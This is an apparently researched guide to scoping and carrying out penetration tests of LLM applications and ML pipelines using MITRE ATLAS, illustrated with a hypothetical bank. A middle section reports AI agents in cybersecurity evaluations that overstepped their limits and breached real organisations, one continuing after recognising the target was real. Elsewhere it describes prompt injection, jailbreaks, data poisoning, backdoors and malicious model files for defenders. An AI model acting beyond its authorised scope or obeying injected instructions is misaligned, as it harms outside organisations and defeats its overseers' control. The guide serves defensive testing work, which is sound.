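# Penetration testing of LLMs and machine-learning pipelines with MITRE ATLAS: scope, methods, and how to check vendors' claims

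## What ATLAS is and what a test based on it involves

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Security firms use ATLAS to plan tests of chatbots, AI agents and machine-learning systems, to label what they find, and to describe their services to buyers.

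### Penetration tests, red teaming and scans

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system and report the weaknesses found, with the permission of the owner, who sets the dates and decides which systems may be tested. The testers behave as an attacker would, often chaining several small weaknesses together until they reach something of value or run out of time. A vulnerability scan is cheaper and shallower. A program compares the system with a list of known faults, such as an outdated software library, and reports every match, usually without anyone trying to exploit the fault. AI red teaming is authorised adversarial testing of an AI system. It often covers more than a penetration test because it may include harmful outputs, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, as well as security. Sales material uses these terms loosely, and an "AI penetration test" may turn out to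 be a scanner with a stored list of prompts.

In a conventional test, it is usually clear whether an attack worked. The tester either has a command line on the server or does not, and the same exploit against the same software will normally work again tomorrow. Language models, however, usually choose each word with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request on one run and comply with it on the next. A single success may be a one-in-a-hundred event, and a single failure does not show that the attack never works. Results can also become outdated even if the customer has not changed any code. According to the entry on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to produce what its developer meant it to withhold) in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), model providers keep updating their guardrails as new prompts appear.

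The attack is written in ordinary language, so it is harder to filter than an attack on a database, which depends on precise syntax that a filter can often recognise. An instruction to a language model can be worded in countless ways, and in many languages and formats. The model also cannot reliably tell text it should obey from text it should only read.

What counts as "exploited" can also be unclear. When MITRE (2023) expanded ATLAS to cover generative AI, it described an attack on MathGPT, a service that used the language model GPT-3 to answer maths questions. An attacker could use crafted prompts to reach the host system's environment variables and the service's API key, through which its use of the model was billed. This is clearly a successful attack, because anyone with the key can run up charges on it. PoisonGPT, from the same announcement, is harder to judge. Researchers modified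 a pre-trained language model to return false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public model hub. Unmodified models also get facts wrong, so a tester would have to decide how many false answers, and on which questions, make the attack a success. Similarly, a chatbot that recites what appear to be its confidential instructions when pressed may have leaked them or made them up, and only someone who has the original text can tell.

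### The parts of the target

An ML pipeline is the chain from data collection through training and model storage to the service that answers requests. A bank that wants a model to spot fraudulent payments, for example, gathers past transactions and pays people, often at an outside labelling firm, to mark the fraudulent ones. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels well enough. Engineers store the resulting file in a model registry. A server loads the file and provides an inference API, through which other programs send in a payment's details and get back a score. ATLAS has entries for every stage of this chain. An attacker can corrupt the labels, plant code in the stored file that runs when someone loads it, or send enough queries through the API to train a copy of the model from its answers.

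An LLM application is a product built around a large language model, usually one that another company trained. The model takes in text and produces text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input, setting out the assistant's role, the topics it may discuss and the information it must not reveal. Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input, so that it can answer from, for example, a company's own policies. The store is itself a valuable target because, according to MITRE, it can hold most of an organisation's internal documents. Tools let the model search a database, send an email, run code or take other actions, and an application whose model chooses which tools to use is called an agent. Many applications also keep a memory across sessions, and all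 of them have a client, the web page or app that displays the output.

These parts matter to a tester because their contents all end up in the model's input. In the ChatGPT plugin leak, another of the incidents in MITRE's 2023 announcement, an attacker could feed a malicious website to ChatGPT through a plugin (an early kind of tool), take control of the chat session and extract the conversation's history. This could happen even if the user typed nothing unwise. A defender could have intervened at the plugin that fetched the page, at the model that followed its text or at the channel that let the data out, so a report that blames only "the AI" doesn't help the owner decide which of these to fix.

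### From a joint project in 2020 to monthly releases

Microsoft, MITRE and a group of outside contributors launched the first version of ATLAS in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The ATLAS website followed in June 2021, with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, as well as 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Much of the early material concerned models that classify or score things. ATLAS gained entries on language models in October 2023. MITRE and the security company Zenity developed 15 more entries, mostly about AI agents, which were added in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

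In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the team had since sped up to monthly releases. They said a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, had helped to develop, update and expand the catalogue by more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Some of those companies sell security products, which is normal for a shared catalogue but probably means that ATLAS grows fastest in the areas its contributors already study.

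MITRE's official data file for ATLAS release 2026.07 contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| 2026.07 (July 2026) | 16 | 101 | 77 |

Other sources give different totals. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, while *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 for the November 2025 release. Both figures may be correct. The 170 most likely combines techniques and sub-techniques from a release slightly older than 2026.07, and the 84 appears to leave sub-techniques out. The total can't be worked out from the identifiers, which run from AML.T0000 to AML.T0115 but skip 15 of the numbers in between. Because ATLAS has a new release every month, any total needs a version number,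 and so does any percentage of ATLAS that a vendor claims to cover.

### Reading an entry

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration. Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are unique to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets to the model, whether through an API, a product that contains it, or the physical place where its data originates. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on. Some of that preparation happens on the attacker's own machines, where the victim cannot see it.

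A technique is a way of reaching a tactic's goal, and a sub-technique is a named variant of a technique. The entry for LLM Prompt Injection shows what MITRE records about each. Its identifier is AML.T0051. Test reports should cite the identifier because names change. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. In prompt injection, an adversary crafts inputs that make a language model act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions and follow the adversary's. The injection may give the attacker a first foothold, bypass defences or issue privileged commands, and its effects can last through a whole session. MITRE created the entry on 25 October 2023 and last modified it on 27 May 2026. The entry lists its platforms as Generative AI and Agentic AI, and its maturity as Realized. It has no link to an equivalent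 in ATT&CK, although many other entries do, including Valid Accounts.

It has three sub-techniques. In direct injection, the attacker types the prompt as a user of the system. In indirect injection, the model takes in the malicious text from another source, such as a website or database, during normal operation. In triggered injection, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment activates the prompt. ATLAS lists Agentic AI as the only platform for triggered injection.

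ATLAS entries overlap. If an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket that an agent later reads through a tool, the attack fits Indirect injection, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093). MITRE acknowledges the overlap in its text for AML.T0099. A jailbreak can serve Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation or Command and Control, depending on what the attacker does next. Two competent testers can therefore label the same attack differently, and a long list of identifiers in a report is weak evidence of many distinct attacks.

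Each mitigation has its own entry, with an ID that starts with AML.M. The entry describes a defence, lists the phases of a system's life to which it applies and places it in a category such as policy or technical control. Some entries also give the defence's limits. According to the entry on capping the number and rate of queries (AML.M0004), caps may not stop attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline copy of the model. Case studies describe particular incidents or demonstrations, such as MathGPT and PoisonGPT, and supply much of the evidence for the techniques. MITRE counted 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council's more recent figures are 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

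### Maturity levels and platform labels

Since September 2025, MITRE has given every technique and sub-technique one of three maturity levels, based on the evidence behind it. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. Release 2026.07 has 18 Feasible entries, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized.

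These levels do not measure danger, since a Feasible technique could ruin a company to which a Realized one is irrelevant. The level of a parent entry can also mislead. LLM Prompt Injection and its Direct variant are Realized, but MITRE rates the Indirect variant only as Demonstrated, although it is the obvious worry for an agent that reads other people's emails. The ratings are also not wholly consistent. Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is Feasible, while the sub-technique for discovering a system prompt (AML.T0069.002) is Demonstrated, though the two describe much the same act. Because undetected attacks leave no incident to record, the levels are better read as the minimum evidence for a technique than as an estimate of how often attacks occur.

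The platform labels show which kinds of system an entry applies to. Enterprise (61 entries) covers ordinary IT, including phishing and stolen accounts. Predictive AI (70) covers models that output a class or a score, such as the bank's fraud detector. Generative AI (92) covers models that produce text, images or other content, and Agentic AI (119) covers systems that act through tools. The counts overlap because an entry can have several labels. Every entry labelled Generative AI is also labelled Agentic AI, and another 27 are labelled Agentic AI alone, so a chatbot with tools is exposed to all the attacks listed for chatbots and some others.

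The labels help testers choose techniques, but they are rough, so testers also need to know the system they are testing. For example, the sub-technique on stolen web session cookies (AML.T0091.001) has only the Predictive AI label, yet its description is largely about chat histories, agent control panels and support systems. A tester who filtered by label alone would leave it out of a chatbot test, where it plainly belongs.

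### ATLAS beside ATT&CK, OWASP and NIST

ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional systems and is several times the size of ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise section alone, along with catalogues of hacking groups and their software. ATT&CK is based on observed intrusions, whereas ATLAS also includes attacks that have worked only in research. The two have also begun to differ in their tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April reports that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment that month, while ATLAS 2026.07 still has the single tactic. The Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation, is a much shorter list of risks for people who build such applications. It lists prompt injection as a weakness to design against, whereas ATLAS lists it as a step an attacker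 takes towards a goal. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that sorts them by the stage of learning they affect and by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Its main use is to give researchers and regulators consistent terms. A report can cite all four without contradiction, but a finding that matches an entry in one won't necessarily match an entry in another.

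### What the catalogue leaves to the tester

A test based on ATLAS typically begins with the client and the testers agreeing which system is in scope and what the testers may do to it. The testers select the techniques that the system's parts make possible and prepare an attack and a definition of success for each. They run each attack, usually many times, and each run is called an attempt. A grader, which may be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person, marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and each marked success is called a flag. Someone then checks the flags and discards any that can't be confirmed. If the testers can reproduce a weakness and state its consequence, they report it as a finding, with the technique's identifier.

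ATLAS describes attack techniques and gives them identifiers, but testers have to design the tests themselves. Its entry for prompt injection, AML.T0051, has no test script, minimum number of attempts or threshold for passing. One firm could send a chatbot ten stored prompts, another could spend a week planting instructions in the documents it retrieves, and both could truthfully say they had tested for prompt injection under ATLAS. MITRE is working to fill part of this gap. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The accompanying code was still awaiting public release in May 2026, and MITRE plans to build it into Caldera, its tool for automated attack emulation. These playbooks would give testers common attacks to run, but the client and the testers would still have to decide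 how deep a test should go and what counts as passing.

ATLAS is not a certification, because it sets no requirements that an auditor could use to pass or fail a product. Terms such as "ATLAS-compliant" have no agreed meaning. The mitigations in ATLAS come closest to requirements, but they are advice about defences and set no level that an organisation must reach.

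## Setting the scope of a test

The scope of a test defines the systems the testers may attack, the kinds of attacker they will imitate, and the conditions under which they must stop. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* covers objectives and scope first, then the system and its threats, and then attack scenarios. Testers who start from a list of attacks are likely to test whatever their tools can run.

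### Listing the systems and their parts

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to start by listing every AI system in operation, rating each one by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact, and naming someone who owns the risk.

A hypothetical bank has two AI systems. The first is a support assistant on its website, built on a language model that another company provides through an API. The assistant retrieves passages from a document store that holds policies, help articles and notes on past support cases. It can also look up a customer's account and open refund tickets, which an employee approves or rejects. The second is a fraud classifier that scores every card payment and holds back those that look suspicious. The bank built it in-house and retrains it every week on past payments, with labels from its fraud analysts and from customers who dispute a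 charge. The training set contains every payment the analysts investigated but only a small sample of the rest.

A useful inventory also records who can change each part and what permissions it has. The entry "account lookup" is too vague because it omits which records the tool can read. If the tool can read every record and relies on the model to select the right one, a customer who manipulates the model may see other people's accounts. The same manipulation gains the attacker much less if the bank's server restricts each lookup to the logged-in customer. The inventory should also record that case notes quote customers' messages, so an outsider can get text into the document store by submitting a complaint.

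The scope also depends on who runs the model. Schellman, which sells such tests, says in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) that an established model provider secures its own API and network. The client still has to protect its API keys, check how its application handles the model's output, and monitor usage to avoid a huge bill. A client that hosts a model itself must also test the controls that keep outsiders away from it. If the client has trained or fine-tuned the model, Schellman adds tests of the training data, possible data leaks, and resistance to attacks on that particular model. The bank therefore needs quite different tests for its two systems.

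### Assets, attackers and the threat model

A threat model describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the circumstances in which someone might exploit them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as the basis of a red-teaming exercise because it determines which tests are fair and how to judge the results. CSET compares this with testing a bank vault. A bank that worries about burglars would give its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that worries about a con artist persuading an employee to open the vault would provide personnel files. Lockpicks might spoil the second test by making the staff suspicious.

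For the invented bank, the assets include customer account data, the money paid out in refunds, the classifier's ability to catch fraud, and the budget for the assistant's model. The likely attackers are a fraudster with an ordinary account, an employee or contractor who can edit documents or labels, and someone who has stolen an engineer's credentials. Customers who mean no harm also belong in the threat model if the bank wants to know whether the assistant gives them bad advice. One of CSET's examples is a general chatbot that gives a user false legal information, which the user then relies on in court.

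Microsoft's AI Red Team uses a similar structure, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out in five parts:

- the system under test
- the actor whom the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures of the attack
- the weakness that makes the attack possible
- the impact

The procedure is the list of steps needed to reproduce the attack. The team maps tactics and techniques to ATT&CK or ATLAS where it can. In one of the paper's examples, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their messages. The weakness is that the model has trouble telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on what the scammer gets the assistant to show the user, such as a link that installs malware.

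Impact comes last in this list, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it and working backwards. Suppose the bank most fears that a fraudster will obtain a refund from another customer's account. The assistant would have to open a ticket for that account. The fraudster could try to persuade the assistant directly, or plant instructions in a case note that the assistant later retrieves while the other customer is logged in. The testers now have two routes to examine, and they know which tool permissions and documents matter to each. If they had started from the ATLAS entry for prompt injection, they might have spent the same time on a less harmful result, such as making the assistant swear.

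### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The first of the paper's eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model may not understand encoded instructions, so attacks that rely on encoding would probably waste the testers' time. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

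The second lesson is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Researchers often study gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to optimise a harmful input. These usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The Microsoft team found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well or better, especially in combination. In one operation, the testers found an attack route that testing the model alone would have missed. They used prompt injection to discover internal functions and then to generate a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

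Language models amplify existing security risks as well as adding new ones, so old weaknesses matter too. In one video-processing product, the team found an outdated component with a long-known type of flaw, not specific to AI, that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The bank should therefore include the web application and servers around its assistant, or confirm that another recent test has covered them.

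The paper's other lessons concern the limits of testing. Red teaming can find new kinds of harm that existing benchmarks don't measure. Automation lets a team try many more attacks, but people still have to set priorities and judge specialised or culturally sensitive output. Harmful content is common and hard to measure, partly because it can appear without an attacker. The only ATLAS technique the paper cites for a test of gender bias in an image generator is access to the model's API, so a client that cares about such harms must add them to the scope separately. The work of securing a system never ends, and the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them.

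The paper's evidence is one company's experience with its own products, illustrated by five case studies. It doesn't compare the success rates of simple and gradient-based attacks, and it covers work done before October 2024, when fewer products acted through tools. Its advice to begin with impact doesn't depend on success rates, though, and is the easiest part for a client to apply.

### How much access the testers get

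The threat model also determines where each attack starts. ATLAS has separate entries for reaching a model through a product that contains it (AML.T0047), through an inference API (AML.T0040) and with full knowledge of its architecture and parameters (AML.T0044). At the bank, an outside user has an ordinary account and the chat window. An insider might be able to edit help articles, correct fraud labels or upload files to the model registry. Full access covers a model's weights, code and configuration, but for the assistant it includes only the system prompt, the tools and their settings, because the bank doesn't have the provider's weights.

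More access generally lets testers find more weaknesses in the same number of days. According to MITRE, attacks that optimise an input with full access to the target model are the most effective. Attacks through an API generally work less well and need more queries, and the victim may be monitoring the API. A tester with two weeks can use full access to make up for some of the time a patient attacker would have. However, a customer might not be able to carry out an attack developed this way.

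The bank can deal with this by testing in two stages. The testers first look for ways around the fraud classifier on a private copy, with full access. They then repeat the most promising attacks as an ordinary customer, who sees only whether a payment goes through. A scope that just says "white-box test" would leave out this difference in access. Attackers may also be able to make up for some of the access they lack by developing an attack on a stand-in model and then using it on the bank's classifier, which ATLAS lists as Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002).

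### Selecting techniques

No team could test all of ATLAS properly in a few weeks. The testers can use the platform labels to start with the 119 Agentic AI entries for the assistant and the 70 Predictive AI entries for the classifier. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) appears only on the assistant's list, and Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) only on the classifier's. The testers then add relevant Enterprise entries, such as Valid Accounts, for the ordinary IT around both systems.

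Next, the testers remove entries that none of the bank's systems could pass or fail. Under Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001), for example, an attacker buys equipment. MITRE rates this technique as Realized, but the bank has nothing to test. The testers then check the remaining entries against the inventory and remove those that need a component the bank does not have.

Maturity is more useful for choosing between entries with similar likely damage and testing costs than as the next filter. Keeping only the Realized entries would remove indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) and AI Agent Tool Invocation, both of which MITRE rates as Demonstrated. A fraudster would need both techniques for the refund attack through a case note.

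Even a technique rated Feasible can belong in the scope of a test. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill for AI services, is Feasible, as are its three sub-techniques. MITRE added the sub-techniques only in March 2026, so evidence for them has had little time to accumulate. Cost Harvesting is worth testing here because the bank pays for its assistant by usage, anyone with an account can send it requests, and testers can estimate the possible loss from a few measured requests.

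Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000), also Feasible, is a less obvious choice. An attacker uses a model's output to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The answer would reveal little at many companies, but at this bank it could suggest that analysts had investigated a customer's payment, because investigated payments make up so much of the training set. The test also takes little effort, since the bank knows which payments it used and can check the testers' guesses.

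### Where scoping fits in OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a test into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described their contents in July, when the text was still a draft open for comment:

1. Planning: agree the objectives, the skills the team needs and the rules of engagement.
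2. Reconnaissance: gather information about the system's design, behaviour and defences.
3. Attack surface mapping: find every point at which someone can reach or influence the system, and match these points to known threats to produce a test plan.
4. Exploitation: carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence: check whether a compromise can outlast a chat session, for instance through the agent's memory, and whether the attacker can gain further powers.
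6. Impact assessment: establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. Reporting: score the results in a way that others can reproduce, and explain them to each audience.
8. Remediation: pair confirmed attacks with ways of detecting them, and add them to the client's regular tests.

In this order, the testers agree on the rules in the first phase but do not have a full test plan until the third. A contract that fixes every technique in advance may therefore commit them to pointless tests or leave out a route they discover during mapping. The bank would do better to fix the permitted systems, data and hours at the start and let the list of techniques change, with a dated note of each change and who approved it.

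### Permission, customer data and the test environment

A client can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The bank can give permission for its website, document store, tools and classifier, but not for the model provider's servers. The testers should read the provider's terms before sending attack prompts, and ask for written permission if the terms are unclear. A provider that mistakes the test for a real attack might suspend the bank's account, which would take the assistant offline.

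The contract should also state who reports a weakness in the provider's model. MITRE notes that many applications use the same models and so share their vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that the testers find at the bank may also work on applications run by the provider's other customers.

Customer data needs its own rules, because a successful attack on the account lookup exposes someone's account. The bank can create fictional customers and let the testers try to reach one customer's data from another's session. If real data appears anyway, the testers should stop, keep only what they need to prove the problem and tell the bank. The rules should also protect data in the testers' logs and tools. Some testing tools run through an outside service, and CSET advises teams to consider whether using one would expose sensitive data.

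Most of the attacks should run on a copy of the system, where testers can corrupt the training data or fill the document store with hostile text without affecting customers. But a copy may have different filters, permissions or documents from the live system, and a copy of the classifier is out of date within a week. The bank could therefore permit a short final check in production, using only the fictional accounts and excluding poisoning tests and any other attack that could change the classifier or affect other users.

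Finally, the rules need stop conditions that testers can recognise under pressure. The bank's testers stop if they see real customer data, reach a system outside the agreed list, exceed the spending limit, slow the service for customers, or find signs that a real attacker is already inside. Both sides name a person who can halt the test at any hour.

### When AI agents attacked systems outside the test

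An AI agent that carries out attacks works from its instructions and whatever its environment allows, whereas human testers can read the contract and ask about anything unclear. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests.

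Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to break into fictional targets in an environment run by an outside firm, Irregular. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

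Anthropic found all three incidents only when it reviewed the logs in late July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had detected the activity. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

The models' own judgement was not a reliable safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after breaking into a real system. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

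Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. These are all the company's own accounts, and in August an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR was still being planned. Even on the more favourable July account, the rules of the test had failed.

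Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external cybersecurity tests after a pause of several weeks. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- They run the test without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target may look for another.
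- They state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- They monitor the run continuously and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

Isolation does not cover tests that deliberately give a model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during such a test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures are still reason enough for a client to ask whether a testing firm will use autonomous agents. At the bank, a firewall should block every address outside the agreed list, regardless of the agent's instructions, and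 a person should be watching whenever an agent runs.

### The scope table and its exclusions

The bank and its testers can now record their decisions. This table shows ten of the ATLAS entries they considered.

| ATLAS entry and maturity | Target | Access | Test | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 (Demonstrated) | Document store | Outside user; insider who edits articles | Place harmless test instructions in case notes and articles, and see whether the assistant follows them | In: customers' words reach the store |
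| AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053 (Demonstrated) | Account lookup and refund tickets | Outside user | From one fictional customer's session, try to read or open a ticket on another's account | In: direct route to data and money |
| Cost Harvesting, AML.T0034 (Feasible) | Assistant's paid API | Outside user | Measure a few costly requests and estimate the cost of a long attack | In, with a spending limit: the bank pays by usage |
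| Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 (Realized) | Fraud classifier | Full access to a copy, then outside user | Change details a fraudster controls and see whether fraudulent payments pass | In: catching fraud is the classifier's purpose |
| Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020 (Realized) | Weekly retraining | Outside user who disputes charges; insider who edits labels | Add false labels to a copy of the data, retrain and compare the results | In, on a copy only: errors could enter every week |
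| Unsafe AI Artifacts, AML.T0011.000 (Realized) | Model registry and server | Insider who can upload files | Upload a model file with a harmless marker and see whether loading it runs the marker | In: the server loads a new file every week |
| Infer Training Data Membership, AML.T0024.000 (Feasible) | Fraud classifier | Insider who sees scores | Guess which payments were in the training set and check against the bank's records | In: membership may reveal an investigation |
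| Extract AI Model, AML.T0024.002 (Realized) | Assistant's language model | Outside user | Train a copy from the model's answers | Out: the model belongs to the provider |
| Denial of AI Service, AML.T0029 (Demonstrated) | Both systems | Outside user | Flood the service with requests | Out: could cut off customers; engineers review request limits instead |
| Physical Environment Access, AML.T0041 (Demonstrated) | None | None | None | Out: neither system takes data from cameras or other sensors |

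The three exclusions have different consequences. Excluding Physical Environment Access creates no gap in the bank's test as long as the inventory is right. Denial of AI Service remains a real threat, and a review of request limits gives weaker evidence than flooding the service with traffic would. The bank can't test whether the provider's model can be extracted, but it can ask how the provider protects it. If the table listed all three only as "out of scope", a manager might assume that none of them mattered.

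For each exclusion that leaves a risk, the bank should therefore record who on its staff has accepted the risk and when the exclusion will be reconsidered. Some changes should prompt an earlier review. If the bank began to accept photographs of cheques, for example, an attacker could alter a cheque before it was photographed, so the next test should include Physical Environment Access.

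## Testing training data, model files and predictive models

An attacker can defeat a fraud classifier without crafting any payments, by changing the labels it learns from or replacing the model file that its server loads. OWASP AI Exchange divides testing into three kinds. Conventional penetration testing covers servers and accounts. Performance validation runs a finished model on examples with known answers to detect lasting changes in its behaviour. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model itself. A pipeline needs all three, and it makes sense to start with the data, because retraining changes the model, and a classifier that resists crafted payments today may no longer do so afterwards.

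### Who can change the training data

Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) covers adding, removing or altering training records, changing their labels, and manipulating the feedback that a system learns from. Testers first find out who could do any of this. They need a diagram of every route into the training set and a test account for each type of user on those routes. At the bank, these are a fraud analyst, a data engineer and an ordinary customer. From each account, testers submit a marked but harmless record or label to a copy of the data store and track it towards training. They note whether a second person has to approve the change, whether a log records who made it, and whether any filter removes it.

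If a marked label from an account that should have read-only access reaches the training set, the testers have found an ordinary access-control failure. But the bank wants customers' disputes to become labels, so a disputed payment reaching the training set isn't evidence of a flaw. To find out how much damage a dishonest customer could do, the testers need to run a poisoning trial.

### Poisoning a copy

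In a poisoning trial, the testers train the classifier twice from the same starting point, once on clean data and once with false records added. They compare the two models on ordinary payments, to catch a general loss of accuracy, and on the particular payments the attacker wants to get through. They should repeat the trial several times, since training usually involves some randomness, so even models trained on the same clean data differ. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, a feature that the attacker adds later (AML.T0043.004). For a fraud classifier, the trigger could be an unusual combination of merchant and amount.

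The result means little without knowing how much training data the testers falsified. If the classifier fails only after a tenth of all labels are falsified, the bank has learned almost nothing, because nobody outside its data team could falsify that many. But if a few dozen false records are enough for the targeted payments to start passing, and one customer with several accounts could create those records in a month, the testers have found an attack that someone could plausibly carry out.

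Performance validation often misses this kind of damage. A standard test set would reveal a general drop in accuracy, but it contains no examples of the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass with its usual score. If the bank draws its test set from the same store of labels as its training set, the test set also contains the attacker's false labels, and predictions that match them count as correct. Testers therefore need some payments whose labels a person has checked independently.

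MITRE notes that the effects of poisoning may persist after the poisoned data is removed. The testers can check this by deleting the false records, retraining and measuring again. The error may survive for some time if each weekly run starts from the previous week's weights instead of from scratch. The testers also have to clean up after the test, as MITRE advises in its red teaming entry, added in July 2026. At a bank that retrains every week, a forgotten test record could affect the next production model.

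A failed trial shows only that one kind of poisoned data, in one amount, did not work. Testers can run many trials on a small fraud classifier. They usually cannot repeat a large language model's original training, so they poison only the fine-tuning stage or work on a smaller model, and the result may not hold for poison in the large model's original training data.

### Datasets and models from outside

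Many pipelines also use data collected outside the company. ATLAS covers this under AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), with separate entries for data, models, software, hardware, container registries and agent tools. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain from the list and serve different content there (AML.T0008.002). ATLAS also describes a case in which someone used a program to produce many altered copies of one ransomware file and submitted them to a popular virus-sharing platform. Some of the copies could not run but still received the label of that ransomware family. A company that trained a malware detector on such data would have used worthless examples without anyone breaking into its network.

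To test how a pipeline imports outside data, the testers set up a private mirror of the source, alter one file and see whether the pipeline accepts it. A pipeline that has stored a checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, should reject the altered version. If it doesn't, the testers report the missing check as a finding. A matching checksum shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint, so a dataset that was already poisoned by then will also match.

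Work from outside labelling firms needs a different test, because there is no original to compare it with. The client can mix in records whose correct labels it already knows. This catches careless or widespread errors better than deliberate ones. If an attacker changes 20 chosen labels in a batch of 100,000, and the client knows the correct labels for 1,000 records picked at random, the chance that those 1,000 include at least one of the 20 is about 18 per cent.

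For models from public hubs, testers check whether the pipeline pins an exact version. An attacker can publish a harmless model or package, wait until many people use it and then replace it with a malicious version, which ATLAS calls an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109). To test for this, testers publish two versions of a harmless model in a repository they control and see whether the pipeline takes the second without approval. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to get a malicious model into a pipeline. An attacker can upload a malicious copy of a good model under a new name, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with a file in transit or in a local cache. Cached copies matter to testers because they can stay malicious while the original on the hub remains clean.

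### Model files that run code

A model file can contain executable instructions as well as the model's weights. The older format for PyTorch models relies on pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can call any function on the machine. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work that found pickle files in circulation that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The newer Safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only the weights and a description of their layout.

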